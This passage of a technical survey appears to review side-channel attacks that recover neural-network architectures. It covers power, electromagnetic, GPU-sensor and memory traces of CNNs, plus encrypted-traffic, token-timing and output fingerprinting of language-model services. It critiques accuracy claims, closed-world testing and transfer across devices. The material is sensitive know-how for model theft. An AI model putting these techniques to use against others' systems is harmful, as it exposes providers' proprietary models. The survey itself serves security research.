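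| Gupta and colleagues | Power draw of NVDLA | LeNet as a whole | Layer types and, probably, the settings of both tested layers | 95 to 100 per cent per setting |
| Kurian and colleagues | Electromagnetic emissions of an Edge TPU | Whole models | Layer types that the attacker can try | 99.91 per cent |
| Sharma | Electromagnetic emissions of an FPGA | Whole architectures; device | Layer types | No accuracy in the abstract |

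### How errors accumulate

High accuracy on single layers does not guarantee a correct network. If an attacker labels each layer correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of getting all n layers right is pⁿ. At 98 per cent accuracy, a sequence of 50 layers is fully correct 36 per cent of the time:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the 124 operations that Hu and colleagues count in ResNet-34, the chance of getting every one right falls to 8 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 50 layers of a network right, the attacker would need about 99.8 per cent accuracy on each.

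What a published accuracy implies for a whole network depends on whether it is measured per layer or per setting. If the 99.91 per cent for *TPUXtract* is per layer, a 50-layer network would be fully correct about 96 per cent of the time. If it is per setting, and each layer has six settings, the figure would be about 76 per cent.

Maia and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 96.8 per cent, measured per sample of the signal rather than per operation, so longer operations count for more. Convolutions take the longest and supply about 75 per cent of the samples. Activation functions make up nearly a third of the operations in the test set but only about 9 per cent of the samples. The F1 score was 0.99 for convolutions, 0.59 for the sigmoid activation function and 0.50 for average pooling. The average F1 score across all twelve types of operation, weighted equally, was 0.79.

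The assumption of independent errors is also wrong for this study. On average, the attacker would have had to correct 11.8 per cent of each sequence. The test set has roughly 90 operations per network, so independent errors at that rate would have left practically no sequence fully correct, but 40 of the 64 were. All the errors were in the other 24, which needed corrections to about 31 per cent of their operations on average. Most errors involved very short operations near the limit of what the sensor could record, so networks with many small layers may account for most of the failures.

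Repeated recordings can remove random errors. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five independent recordings is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Voting does not help if the classifier makes the same mistake on every recording, which is likely when it has never seen a layer of that kind.

Repeated blocks within a network help in a similar way. Hu and colleagues print one predicted sequence for ResNet-34, and its only errors are an extra ReLU in each of the last two blocks. The other fourteen blocks lack this ReLU, so an attacker would probably notice the errors. But the attacker would be assuming that all the blocks are alike, which may not be true of a new family.

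### What a partly correct sequence reveals

An attacker can recognise a related family from an imperfect layer sequence, such as one missing a few activations, because the pattern of additions and concatenations is still visible. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, an addition follows every two convolutions on the main path, and in ResNet-50 it follows every three. DenseNet and Inception have concatenations, while VGG has neither additions nor concatenations.

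The differences between known networks are often much larger than the reading errors. An error rate of 0.040 for ResNet-34 means about five corrections. ResNet-18 has 68 operations, 56 fewer than ResNet-34, so turning one sequence into the other takes at least 56 corrections. An attacker could compare the reconstructed sequence with those of all known networks to find the closest. If even the closest needs many corrections, the victim may belong to a new family. The sequence would also show where the victim differs from the closest known network, which a family classifier's label would not.

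A slightly unusual design is harder to distinguish from a reading error. Since DeepSniffer got about 13 per cent of NASNet wrong, a similar difference between a reconstruction and a known network would be weak evidence of a new design. The differences would have to be concentrated in one place, or recur in every block, to suggest a real design change.

Labels alone also miss some differences. ResNeXt-50 runs the same types of layer in the same order as ResNet-50, but its blocks have different widths and some of its convolutions are split into groups. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Maia and colleagues estimate grouping. Their methods would probably identify ResNeXt as a ResNet with unusual layer sizes, which is still useful to an attacker who wants to know the general design.

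### Layer types absent from training

A classifier that labels layers is still a closed-set classifier, so DeepSniffer would give an eighth type of layer one of its seven labels. Layer-by-layer reconstruction improves on classifying whole families because many families share the same layers, but it does not help with a family whose main operation is new.

None of the layer lists used by Hu, Maia or Gupta and their colleagues includes attention. In a transformer, DeepSniffer might correctly label many of the matrix multiplications as fully connected layers and the shortcuts as additions, but it would have no correct label for the softmax inside the attention layer. The attacker would get a sequence with few or no convolutions, which would at least rule out the usual convolutional families.

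Mixture-of-experts layers send each piece of input to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, so the operations that run depend on the input. One trace would show only the experts that ran, so the attacker would need traces from varied inputs to estimate how many the layer has.

Side-channel research has been slow to address these designs. Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers as a direction for future research. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) analyses electromagnetic emissions from language models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, but it does so to recover users' interactions rather than the models' layers.

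Attackers can add new layer types by enrolment, which Hu and colleagues expect to be easy with their method. One new label would then cover every network family that uses that layer.

What the classifier has learned about context would also need updating, because context helps most when a new family follows the conventions of the old ones. In the random training networks of Hu and colleagues, the basic convolutional blocks all include a ReLU. By design, MobileNetV2 has no ReLU after the last convolution of each block, so a classifier that relies on context might insert one that isn't there.

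The dimension checks have the same weakness. Maia and colleagues require that a convolution's output be no larger than its input. This rule suits image classifiers, but it would exclude the correct answer for networks that enlarge an image step by step, such as many image generators. Maia and colleagues acknowledge that these networks need different rules.

### Fused operations and finer measurements

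Software that prepares a network for use often fuses several operations into one to save time. A convolution and the batch normalisation and ReLU that follow it can run as a single GPU program. If the software also fused the additions, ResNet-34 would shrink from 124 operations to about 39. The attacker would have fewer chances to make an error, but the additions that identify a ResNet would no longer appear as separate steps.

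Maia and colleagues note that fused operations are in effect new classes for the classifier, and suggest training with the optimisation switched both on and off. That works for software the attacker can obtain. But a new compiler version may fuse different operations or compute convolutions differently, which would make the old training data out of date even if the network had not changed. *NNReArch* uses this as a defence by changing how the software schedules a network's operations.

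Attacks on FPGAs also depend heavily on knowing the accelerator's settings, which Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) try to recover in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*. Similarly, the classifiers of Maia and colleagues worked best when the attacker trained them on the same GPU model as the victim's.

Layer-by-layer attacks also require finer measurements than family classifiers do. Arefin and Serwadda read the GPU's power draw every 10 milliseconds, which is too slow to separate most layers. The magnetic sensor took a reading every 21 microseconds, but short operations were still hard to measure. The GPU also had to process a large batch, typically 64 to 96 images for networks of standard size, because a single image did not keep it busy enough to produce a clear signal. An attacker who cannot submit a batch that large has to wait for the victim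 to run one.

Gupta and colleagues recorded a full run of LeNet at 2 million samples per second and saw three peaks from its convolutional and fully connected layers, but could not see the pooling or activation layers. To see more, they sampled at 2 billion per second. Their oscilloscope could not store a full run at that rate, so they ran the network repeatedly and recorded a different part each time. This method requires physical access to the chip and a victim that repeats the same computation on request, whereas many family classifiers use readings available to any program on the machine.

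## Experiments with changed devices, software and background load

A trace reflects everything the machine was doing, not just the network. A classifier trained on one quiet device therefore learns what a ResNet looks like on that device, in that software, with nothing else running. A change in any of these can make the same ResNet unrecognisable. A faster chip shortens the trace, and a second program adds its own memory use and processor load. Different software may compute the same layer by a different method. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a GPU running a 12-layer convolutional network. The software used Fourier transforms for layers 5 to 8 and matrix multiplication for the other convolutions, and the two methods left visibly different signals.

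A real victim may differ from the training data in both family and conditions. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier on ResNet and VGG, and the victim is a MobileNet on a board that is also encoding video. If the classifier rejects the trace, the attacker can't tell whether the unfamiliar network or the background load caused the rejection. The experiments below change the conditions but keep to families from the training data. Some also use new variants of those families, the closest any of these studies comes to changing both family and conditions.

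### A second program on the same device

In their attack, Patwari and colleagues assume that the victim's device runs only the neural network. To test the attack without this assumption, they ran a second program on the Jetson Nano that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted random text with AES, a standard cipher. They varied the memory load by changing the length of the text, and used the classifier they had already trained on traces recorded without background load.

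| Text encrypted in the background | Known variants (%) | New variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 87.2 |
| 10 megabytes | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| 50 megabytes | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| 100 megabytes | 16.9 | 21.4 |

Rescaling each trace to run from 0 to 1 removes constant background memory use, but not fluctuating use. If the victim's memory use varies by 200 megabytes, a background swing of 10 megabytes makes up at most 5 per cent of the combined range. A swing of 100 megabytes can make up a third of it, enough to hide much of the shape of the victim's memory curve.

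The lightest load mainly affected ResNets and DenseNets. Patwari and colleagues think the classifier probably misclassified the large ResNets as DenseNet or Inception and the small ones as ShuffleNet. If so, it relied on size when the shape was less clear. It could still recognise AlexNet and VGG at 50 megabytes.

At 100 megabytes, the classifier did better on new variants than on known ones, probably because the new variants came from fewer families. They came from five families in equal numbers, so a classifier that always named the same one of those five would score 20 per cent. On the known variants, which came from eight families, it would score 12.5 per cent. The real classifier scored only slightly higher than this baseline on each test.

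The 10-megabyte row shows the effect of changing the variant and the conditions together. The background program reduced accuracy on known variants by about an eighth. With the same proportional loss, accuracy on new variants would have been 76 per cent, but it was 69.6. Each change may worsen the effect of the other. But ResNet and DenseNet supplied two-fifths of the new-variant traces and only a quarter of the known-variant traces, so the mix of families could account for some of the difference.

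Patwari and colleagues consider the heaviest load unrealistic because it would also slow the victim's application considerably. They add that an attacker who knows what clean traces look like might be able to spot and discard noisy ones. Discarding them makes sense if every victim belongs to a known family, but otherwise the attacker could easily mistake a new family's trace for noise and discard it too. Training on traces with background activity might work better, but they did not test this, and AES was the only background program they tried.

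### Networks adapted to another task

Patwari and colleagues also imitated a developer who retrains a published network for a new task. They replaced the last layer to suit CIFAR-10, which has 10 labels instead of 1,000 and images 32 pixels wide instead of 224. The original classifier identified the family of 71.7 per cent of the known variants and 82.4 per cent of the new ones.

The classifier probably did better on the new variants because only the test on known variants included AlexNet, which it got wrong every time. That test had seven families because Inception could not process such small images. If each family supplied the same number of traces, accuracy on the six families other than AlexNet was about 84 per cent, close to the result for new variants.

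AlexNet may not have been the same network in this test. PyTorch's standard version shrinks a 32-pixel image to a single pixel before the last pooling layer, which requires an input at least three pixels wide. The researchers must have either modified the network or enlarged the images, but the paper does not say which.

The experiment also changed both the image size and the last layer, and the image size probably mattered more. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, and the amount of computation in convolutional layers grows roughly in proportion. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs of normal size would change the trace far less. The figures of 71.7 and 82.4 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic for typical retrained networks.

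Anwar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also used networks adapted to CIFAR-10, and their random forest identified every network from its GPU profile. Their collection included Inception-v3, so they presumably used larger images, at least for that network.

One of their classifiers, a neural network, did less well when it used all of the roughly 450 measurements of GPU functions. It scored 99.9 per cent on unmodified networks but 61.4 per cent on adapted ones. With only the 25 most useful measurements, it scored 95.2 per cent on the adapted networks. The extra measurements did not lower its score in the closed-world test, so that test did not reveal that the classifier relied on details that retraining would change.

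### Repeating the attack on another device

Researchers can test an attack on a second device in two ways. They can train a new classifier on traces from that device, which shows whether the device leaks the same kind of information. Or they can apply the old classifier to the second device, which shows whether the attack works without a copy of the victim's hardware. Papers may call either result "portability", but success in the first test is weak evidence of success in the second.

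Patwari and colleagues ran the first kind of test on two more powerful boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2, with the same networks as on the Nano.

| Measurements | NX, known (%) | NX, new (%) | TX2, known (%) | TX2, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, GPU and processor | 98.5 | 79.8 | 98.9 | 95.6 |
| Memory and GPU | 98.9 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| Memory and processor | 98.2 | 77.4 | 97.9 | 94.0 |
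| GPU and processor | 94.7 | 77.2 | 97.1 | 82.0 |
| Memory | 98.6 | 76.8 | 99.7 | 88.8 |
| GPU | 94.5 | 79.0 | 97.5 | 60.6 |
| Processor | 83.2 | 65.2 | 90.8 | 89.6 |

On new variants, GPU load was the best single measurement on the NX and the worst on the TX2, while processor load was the worst on the NX and the best on the TX2. One reason is that the families that look alike differ between the boards. On the NX, for example, ResNet and DenseNet look alike, and GPU load helps to separate them.

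The hardware probably matters as well. In its default mode, the NX keeps only two processor cores active, while the TX2 keeps four, so processor load provides fewer series on the NX. GPU load is a percentage of the GPU's capacity, so the same network will produce different percentages on the NX's 384-core GPU and the TX2's 256-core GPU. None of this explains why, on the TX2, GPU load identified 97.5 per cent of known variants but only 60.6 per cent of new ones. Perhaps GPU load fluctuated in ways specific to each variant.

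A classifier trained on the Nano with all three measurements could not have processed traces from the NX without changes, because it was built for load figures from four processor cores and traces of eight seconds. The networks finished sooner on the two more powerful boards, so Patwari and colleagues shortened the traces there to 4.5 seconds.

Nazari and colleagues also claim portability, based on two Intel processors and an AMD machine with a GPU. They too ran the first kind of test. They report a separate accuracy for each machine but no test of one machine's classifier on another. For the attacker with full control, they tuned each machine's power limit for the best accuracy, setting it at 80, 75 and 65 per cent of the lowest power the machine drew while running the models. They assume the attacker knows the victim's platform and has a similar processor.

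In AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, Kurian says that an attacker targeting Google's Edge TPU similarly needs another device with the same specifications.

Even two devices of the same model are not identical. Zhang (2026), writing about side-channel attacks in general, notes that the device an attacker trains on and the target can differ in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. Patwari and colleagues trained and tested on what they call the attacker's device, so they did not test transfer from one Nano to another. Sharma's SNATCH, the layer-by-layer attack on an FPGA, did include a second device.

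### Carrying one classifier to another GPU

Anwar and colleagues ran the second kind of test with two Nvidia cards, the Tesla T4 for data centres and the Quadro RTX 8000 for workstations. They trained classifiers on profiles of unmodified networks collected on one card, then tested them on profiles of networks adapted to CIFAR-10 collected on the other. The table compares five of these classifiers, all using the 25 selected measurements. The "same card" column gives results for classifiers trained on the T4 and tested on adapted networks on the T4.

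| Classifier | Same card, exact model (%) | Quadro to Tesla, exact model (%) | Quadro to Tesla, family (%) | Tesla to Quadro, exact model (%) | Tesla to Quadro, family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100 | 71.4 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 96.3 |
| Random forest | 100 | 42.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Nearest centroid | 100 | 35.6 | 76.3 | 28.3 | 50.5 |
| K nearest neighbours | 100 | 35.2 | 74.1 | 28.1 | 51.2 |
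| Logistic regression | 100 | 34.1 | 78.5 | 28.5 | 48.1 |

All five classified adapted networks perfectly when the card stayed the same, so the change of card must have caused most of the losses in accuracy. Anwar and colleagues found that the two cards run largely the same GPU functions for a given network. However, the functions' running times differ between the cards, and many of the measurements are times.

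The paper's summary gives the accuracy across GPUs as 75 per cent, which is the best result of the best classifier, naive Bayes. An attacker without the victim's card would have no obvious reason to choose naive Bayes, because all five classifiers look equally good on the attacker's own card. The random forest, which the paper calls the best model overall in its main test, would have identified fewer than half of the networks.

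Family accuracy fell less, and naive Bayes identified the right family about 96 per cent of the time in both directions. This is the best evidence in these studies that a family classifier can work on a device it was not trained on. Most of the other classifiers were much less accurate at identifying families when trained on the Tesla and tested on the Quadro than the other way round. A possible reason is that the researchers appear to have selected the 25 measurements using profiles from the Tesla T4, which may have favoured classifiers tested on that card.

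Anwar and colleagues conclude that their side channel is "hardware-agnostic" within a generation of GPUs, but two cards, both from Nvidia's Turing generation, are limited evidence for such a strong claim. A newer generation may run different functions for the same layer, in which case the classifier would lack the measurements it relies on.

### Frameworks and compressed networks

Changing the framework can have this effect on a single card. Anwar and colleagues profiled 24 image networks in TensorFlow and found that they used largely different GPU functions from the PyTorch versions. A random forest trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow ones identified the exact network in 51.6 per cent of cases and the family in 91.0 per cent. When the training and test frameworks were swapped, it identified the exact network in 41.1 per cent of cases and the family in 66.9 per cent.

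The 91.0 per cent result is surprisingly high for networks that share so few functions with the training data. Eight of the 24 networks were EfficientNets, so always predicting "EfficientNet" would be right for a third of them, which leaves most of the result unexplained. Some functions may be common to both frameworks and distinctive enough to reveal the family.

When the researchers trained the random forest on profiles from both frameworks, it was right every time. This solves the problem for an attacker who knows which frameworks to include. But this is another closed-world result, because every combination of network and framework was in the training data. A third framework could cause the same drop.

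Patwari and colleagues trained a new classifier on TensorFlow traces, so their TensorFlow experiment did not test whether an existing classifier still works when the software changes. The new classifier scored 99.1 per cent on known variants, which shows that families also differ from one another in TensorFlow. The test covered few families, partly because the Nano ran out of memory on the VGGs and the larger ResNets.

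Networks on small devices are often quantised, meaning that their weights are stored with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. None of the studies discussed here trains a family classifier on full-precision networks and tests it on quantised ones. Quantisation could greatly affect any classifier that relies on size. The weights of ResNet-50 take up about 102 megabytes at 32 bits and 26 at 8 bits, which is less than the weights of ResNet-18 take up at full precision. A classifier that uses the shape of a rescaled memory curve might be less affected, but quantised layers may also run different functions.

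Anwar and colleagues tested networks pruned by setting half of the weights to zero, and their random forest still identified all of them. But the zeros were scattered through the layers, and ordinary GPU software multiplies by zero as it would by any other number, so the pruning probably left the amount of computation almost unchanged. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the classifier could identify networks compressed by methods that make them smaller or faster.

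### Training for unfamiliar devices

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's device can train a classifier on several devices and hope it learns what they have in common. Xiao and colleagues recorded five Nvidia GPUs from two generations, varying the image and batch sizes. Their system, ModelSpy, reconstructs a network layer by layer from up to six metres away. On 260 networks it was not trained on, it labelled 97.6 per cent of time steps with the correct layer type.

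The networks in that test were new, but all five GPUs were also in the training data. Xiao and colleagues say the attacker does not need to know the victim's GPU model, but gets the best results when they do.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to unfamiliar devices much more directly with *PD-Net*. PD-Net attacks cryptographic code, so its results show only what such methods can achieve on another task. The researchers trained it on nine sets of power or electromagnetic traces from small ARM and AVR processors and an FPGA, then applied it to other devices without adaptation. It succeeded in 29 of 70 settings, compared with four for the best earlier method.

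PD-Net tries to separate the part of a trace that comes from the algorithm from the part that comes from the device. One of its training penalties is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the features from two devices are. In its usual form, for n traces x from one device and m traces y from another, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = ‖(1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(yⱼ)‖²,

where φ is a function that turns each trace's features into a longer list of numbers. If the averages differ, the penalty pushes the network towards features that look the same on both devices.

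Researchers could try this on architecture traces without much new equipment. Patwari and colleagues have recordings of the same networks on three boards, so they could train on two and test on the third. This may be harder than the cryptographic task, because the features that distinguish families can depend on the board. A classifier restricted to features that look the same on the Nano and the NX might confuse DenseNet with both Inception, which it resembles on the Nano, and ResNet.

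## Measurements on transformers and language-model services

The convolutional families in the earlier experiments differ in how their layers connect, whereas most language models repeat much the same transformer block. Developers mainly vary the number of blocks, their width and the number of attention heads (units that work in parallel within each attention layer). A family name such as Llama or Qwen is therefore often a better guide to who trained the model than to how it works.

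*Energon* includes models from different families with very similar architectures. MarianMT's English-to-French translator and the smallest T5, a general text model from Google, both have six encoder and six decoder layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers for each piece of text. Meta's larger translation model matches T5-large in layers, heads and vector size. A classifier trained only on T5 might infer these features correctly for either translation model, but it would have no good basis for labelling the model as anything but T5.

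An observer on the internet has a further problem, because the traffic also depends on the system that runs the model. *Mirage* (2026) divides the work into two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token (a word or part of a word). In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one by one. For an answer of N tokens, the delay that a user sees is

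time to first token + Σ (gap before token i), for i = 2 to N.

The time to first token mostly reflects queueing and prefill, and the gaps between later tokens mostly reflect decoding, but both depend on more than the architecture. Many services save time by reusing results for prompt openings they have already processed. In *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the time saved varied with the model's size, the prompt's length, the load and the type of GPU. Some services also use speculative decoding, in which a process that needs less compute drafts several tokens and the model accepts or rejects them together. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that the number of accepted tokens affects the size and boundaries of the packets.

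### Power and temperature on a shared GPU

The attacker in *Energon* rents a virtual machine on the same physical GPU as the victim instead of monitoring network traffic. Cloud providers can divide a GPU's memory and computing units between customers, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card, and any user can read them. The researchers reported this to Nvidia, which replied that security-sensitive customers should have these readings switched off.

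The experiments used eight language models and eight vision transformers on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers recorded 100 traces of each model, with about seven readings a second for two minutes, and trained a small convolutional network on 80 per cent of the traces. The last column below gives the score of a classifier that always names the largest family, assuming each model has the same number of traces.

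| Models | Families (number of models) | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Largest family only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | T5 (4), Meta (2), Google (1), MarianMT (1) | 95 | 89 | 50 |
| Vision | Meta (3), Google (2), Microsoft (2), Apple (1) | 91.25 | 84.75 | 37.5 |

The paper's headline figures are over 89 per cent for language models and 100 per cent for hyperparameters (design settings such as the number of layers). The hyperparameter figure comes from separate classifiers for each family. One classifier picks the number of attention heads for a T5 model. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so the number of heads identifies the model. Another decides whether a Meta language model has 12 or 24 layers, with only two models to choose between.

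The classifiers made errors only between families, not within them. We would expect this if they relied mainly on size, because members of one family differ in size, while members of different families can be nearly identical in shape.

*Energon* used traces from every model in both training and testing, so it held out no family or variant. Three of the family labels each covered only one model. The paper describes its classifiers as trained to detect "known architectural patterns".

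The labels would also complicate a held-out-family test. The only model labelled "Google" in the language set is MADLAD-400, which uses the T5 architecture. If the researchers left it out of training and the classifier called it T5, that would count as an error even though the classifier had identified the architecture correctly. Similarly, Meta's DeiT-Base has the same width and number of layers and heads as Google's ViT-Base.

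Predicting the settings directly could avoid this problem, and *Energon* comes close to doing so with nine transformers that the researchers built. One classifier picks the number of heads, and a second then picks the number of layers from the layer counts seen in training with that number of heads. Accuracy was 100 per cent for heads and at least 96.25 per cent for layers. But the eight-head models had either 6 or 12 layers, so the classifiers could not correctly identify a new model with eight heads and 24 layers, even though the training data included 24-layer models with more heads. Predicting the two numbers separately would remove this restriction, and the researchers could test that approach by leaving each of the nine models out of training in turn.

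Other work on the same GPU had little effect on accuracy. Average family accuracy was 89.25 per cent with matrix multiplication running alongside the victim. This is much better than Patwari and colleagues achieved with background encryption, but it would be less impressive if the training traces included the same background work.

Temperature may be a weaker cue in practice than in these experiments. Every trace started with the GPU at 28°C, so the classifier could learn how quickly each model heated it. A GPU that has been busy for hours is already warm, so an attacker would probably need training traces from a warm GPU.

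### Encrypted traffic from language models

Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models in 100 separate sessions, which gave 60,000 recordings of encrypted traffic. They downloaded all ten models from Hugging Face and ran them on their own server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs, although they describe the targets as cloud services. The recordings therefore lack the variety of hardware, software and customer load found at a commercial provider.

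The classifier was a random forest trained on 168 statistics computed from each recording, which described the size, direction, timing and order of packets. It was tested on prompts that were not used in training, and its balanced accuracy, which gives each language model equal weight, was 97.7 per cent.

Most of the information was in the bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. With one recording per model and prompt, all 168 statistics gave 95.7 per cent and the burst statistics alone gave 94.2 per cent. Timing alone gave 66.5 per cent, and total volume and direction gave 30.2 per cent.

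Some of the burst information may have little to do with the neural network. The smallest burst in an answer hardly varied for any one model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the serving software could explain this. For example, if every message included the model's name, a longer name would make every message longer. Such a cue would be very helpful for recognising a known model but would not help a classifier work out the family of an unknown one.

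The classifier also separated two models with the same architecture. MegaScience-Qwen3-14B is a version of Qwen3-14B-Base with further training in scientific reasoning, and the classifier recognised the two in 96.7 and 100 per cent of cases. Its most common error was to confuse a Phi model with a Llama derivative, although their architectures differ. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic identifies the deployed system as a whole, including the model's training and writing style.

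Two further tests support this conclusion. Accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent when the researchers added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Accuracy was 75.0 per cent at 0.3, 88.8 per cent at 0.5 and 80.0 per cent at 1.5. The architectures were the same throughout, so the drops in accuracy must come from changes in the answers and how the server sent them.

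### A longer list of candidates

The fall from 98.5 to 92.2 per cent between five and 20 candidates, mentioned earlier, came from a test in which every model was in the training data. With a simpler set of 35 statistics, the score fell from 76.0 to 48.8 per cent, so the choice of features matters a lot when there are many candidates.

The difficulty this test measures is crowding: with more models on the list, more of them produce similar traffic. An attacker with recordings of only five of the 20 would do far worse. If the victim were equally likely to be any of the 20, overall accuracy would be

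5/20 × 98.5 ≈ 24.6 per cent.

Leaving models out of the training list therefore lowers accuracy far more than lengthening the list does. If each doubling of the list continued to reduce accuracy by about three percentage points, a classifier trained on 320 models would still be right about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has tested that, and the loss per doubling could well grow.

The existing recordings would allow a better test. Pouryousef and colleagues could remove MegaScience from training and see whether the classifier assigns its traffic to the Qwen model that MegaScience came from. They could then remove every model built on Qwen and see how the classifier labels those models' traces.

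### The time between tokens

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) rely more directly on the pace of decoding. They had six small language models repeat identical text on the same GPU, and the gaps between tokens still differed from model to model. This is evidence that the timing carries information about the computation as well as the wording.

Encryption does not hide these gaps, and a constant network delay does not change them. If the server sends token i at time tᵢ, the network takes l seconds on average, and this token's delay differs from the average by εᵢ, the token arrives at tᵢ + l + εᵢ. The gap that the observer measures is then

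(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ).

The average delay l cancels out, and only its variation from packet to packet remains. The formula assumes one token per packet, but in tests on OpenAI's models, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) found that some packets carried several tokens, and used packet size to estimate how many.

Alhazbi and colleagues studied 16 small open models from five families, including Gemma, Llama and Phi, and ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Their classifier uses 36 statistics on the timing and size of packets. For the proprietary models, they trained it on traffic from one setting and report F1 scores of 85 per cent on a different day, 74 per cent on a different network and 71 per cent through a virtual private network.

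These conditions are harder than those in most closed-world tests, and the scores are well above the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten models. The intended user is a customer who suspects that a reseller is passing off another company's model as its own, but the test included no model outside the fixed list of candidates.

In reviewing earlier work, Alhazbi and colleagues describe a memory-based attack on edge devices that classified "previously unseen LLM families" with 92 per cent accuracy. The unseen items were presumably new models from families in the training data, since a supervised classifier cannot name a family for which it has no label. The result therefore probably does not supply the missing test on held-out families.

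Timing can also reveal other properties of models from almost any family, such as the length of their answers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) estimates this length from how long a neighbouring GPU is busy, and reports success on Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Answer length means the same thing in every family, so estimating it is easier to extend to new families than predicting a family name, but it reveals almost nothing about the architecture.

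### Numerical traces of the serving system

In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and identify the inference system running it. Their attacker knows the model and reads its ordinary text answers, so this is not the kind of side-channel attack used in the other experiments. But the results show how much the inference system can affect what an outsider observes.

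Computers round numbers during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different GPUs and software libraries do their calculations in different orders. In one example from Wimbauer and colleagues, a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1 gives about 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

Such differences can occasionally change an answer. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same Qwen model gave "no" a probability of 62 per cent on one system and 44 per cent on another. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the two systems would give opposite answers.

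The researchers collected thousands of prompts likely to expose such differences and ran them on 30 combinations of four inference engines (the software that schedules requests), six attention libraries and three GPUs. At temperature zero, random forests identified the engine, library and GPU every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. With random sampling, average accuracy ranged from 76 to 80 per cent for the engine (guessing would give 25), 46 to 71 per cent for the library (17) and 58 to 78 per cent for the GPU (33).

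Wimbauer and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a held-out-family test. For instance, they removed every system with an A100 from training and tested only on A100 systems. The GPU classifier could not have named the A100, but the engine classifier could still recognise a familiar engine on an unfamiliar GPU. They report that engine identification held up best in this experiment. An architecture study could use the same design to test, for example, whether a classifier can estimate the depth of a network from a new family.

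The method needs a reference copy of each candidate system. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers cannot build one for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that the method may not work on those systems at all.

### Families from single-token answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) also uses outputs rather than a side channel, but it covers many more models and includes a leave-one-out test of families. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. The answers were far from random. When asked for the number in English, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

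To compare two models, Bruckner measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each request and averages the results. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q with average M, the divergence is

JSD = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q)),

where H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.81 − ½ (0 + 1) = 0.31. It is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for models that never give the same answer.

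Bruckner then left out each model in turn and assigned it to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was correct for 59.5 per cent of models, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. The calculation included only the 163 models with at least one relative in the collection. This is a held-out-variant test, because the collection still contained other members of the left-out model's family.

The score partly reflects the labels. Seventeen of the models belong to a family called "other", a mixture of unrelated developers, and only about one of them got that label. Without them, the score would be about 66 per cent. Results for the real families varied widely:

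| Family | Models | Assigned to the correct family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 90 |
| GLM | 12 | 83 |
| Mistral | 16 | 81 |
| Qwen | 30 | 73 |
| Claude | 12 | 58 |
| Llama | 12 | 58 |
| Gemini | 11 | 55 |

Further training can hide a model's origins. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is a documented descendant of Llama, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Side-channel measurements of the layer structure might still reveal the Llama design, because further training usually leaves that structure unchanged. Conversely, two unrelated models with the same layer structure could draw power similarly but give quite different answers. The 59.5 per cent figure is therefore a useful comparison, but not an estimate of what a side-channel classifier would achieve.

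Bruckner has published the raw answers, so turning this into a held-out-family test would be easy. One could remove all twelve GLM models from the reference collection and check whether each is unusually far from the remaining models.

### When the provider changes something

A customer or attacker usually cannot tell when a provider replaces a GPU, updates its software or moves a model to another data centre. The studies of language models tested several such changes, but they used different signals and had different goals.

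| Change | What the test identifies | Matched conditions | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Model | 93.2% | 69.5% | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| Sampling temperature | Model | 93.2% | 75.0 to 88.8% | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| Batch size | Engine, library or GPU | 100% | 68 to 99% | Wimbauer and colleagues |
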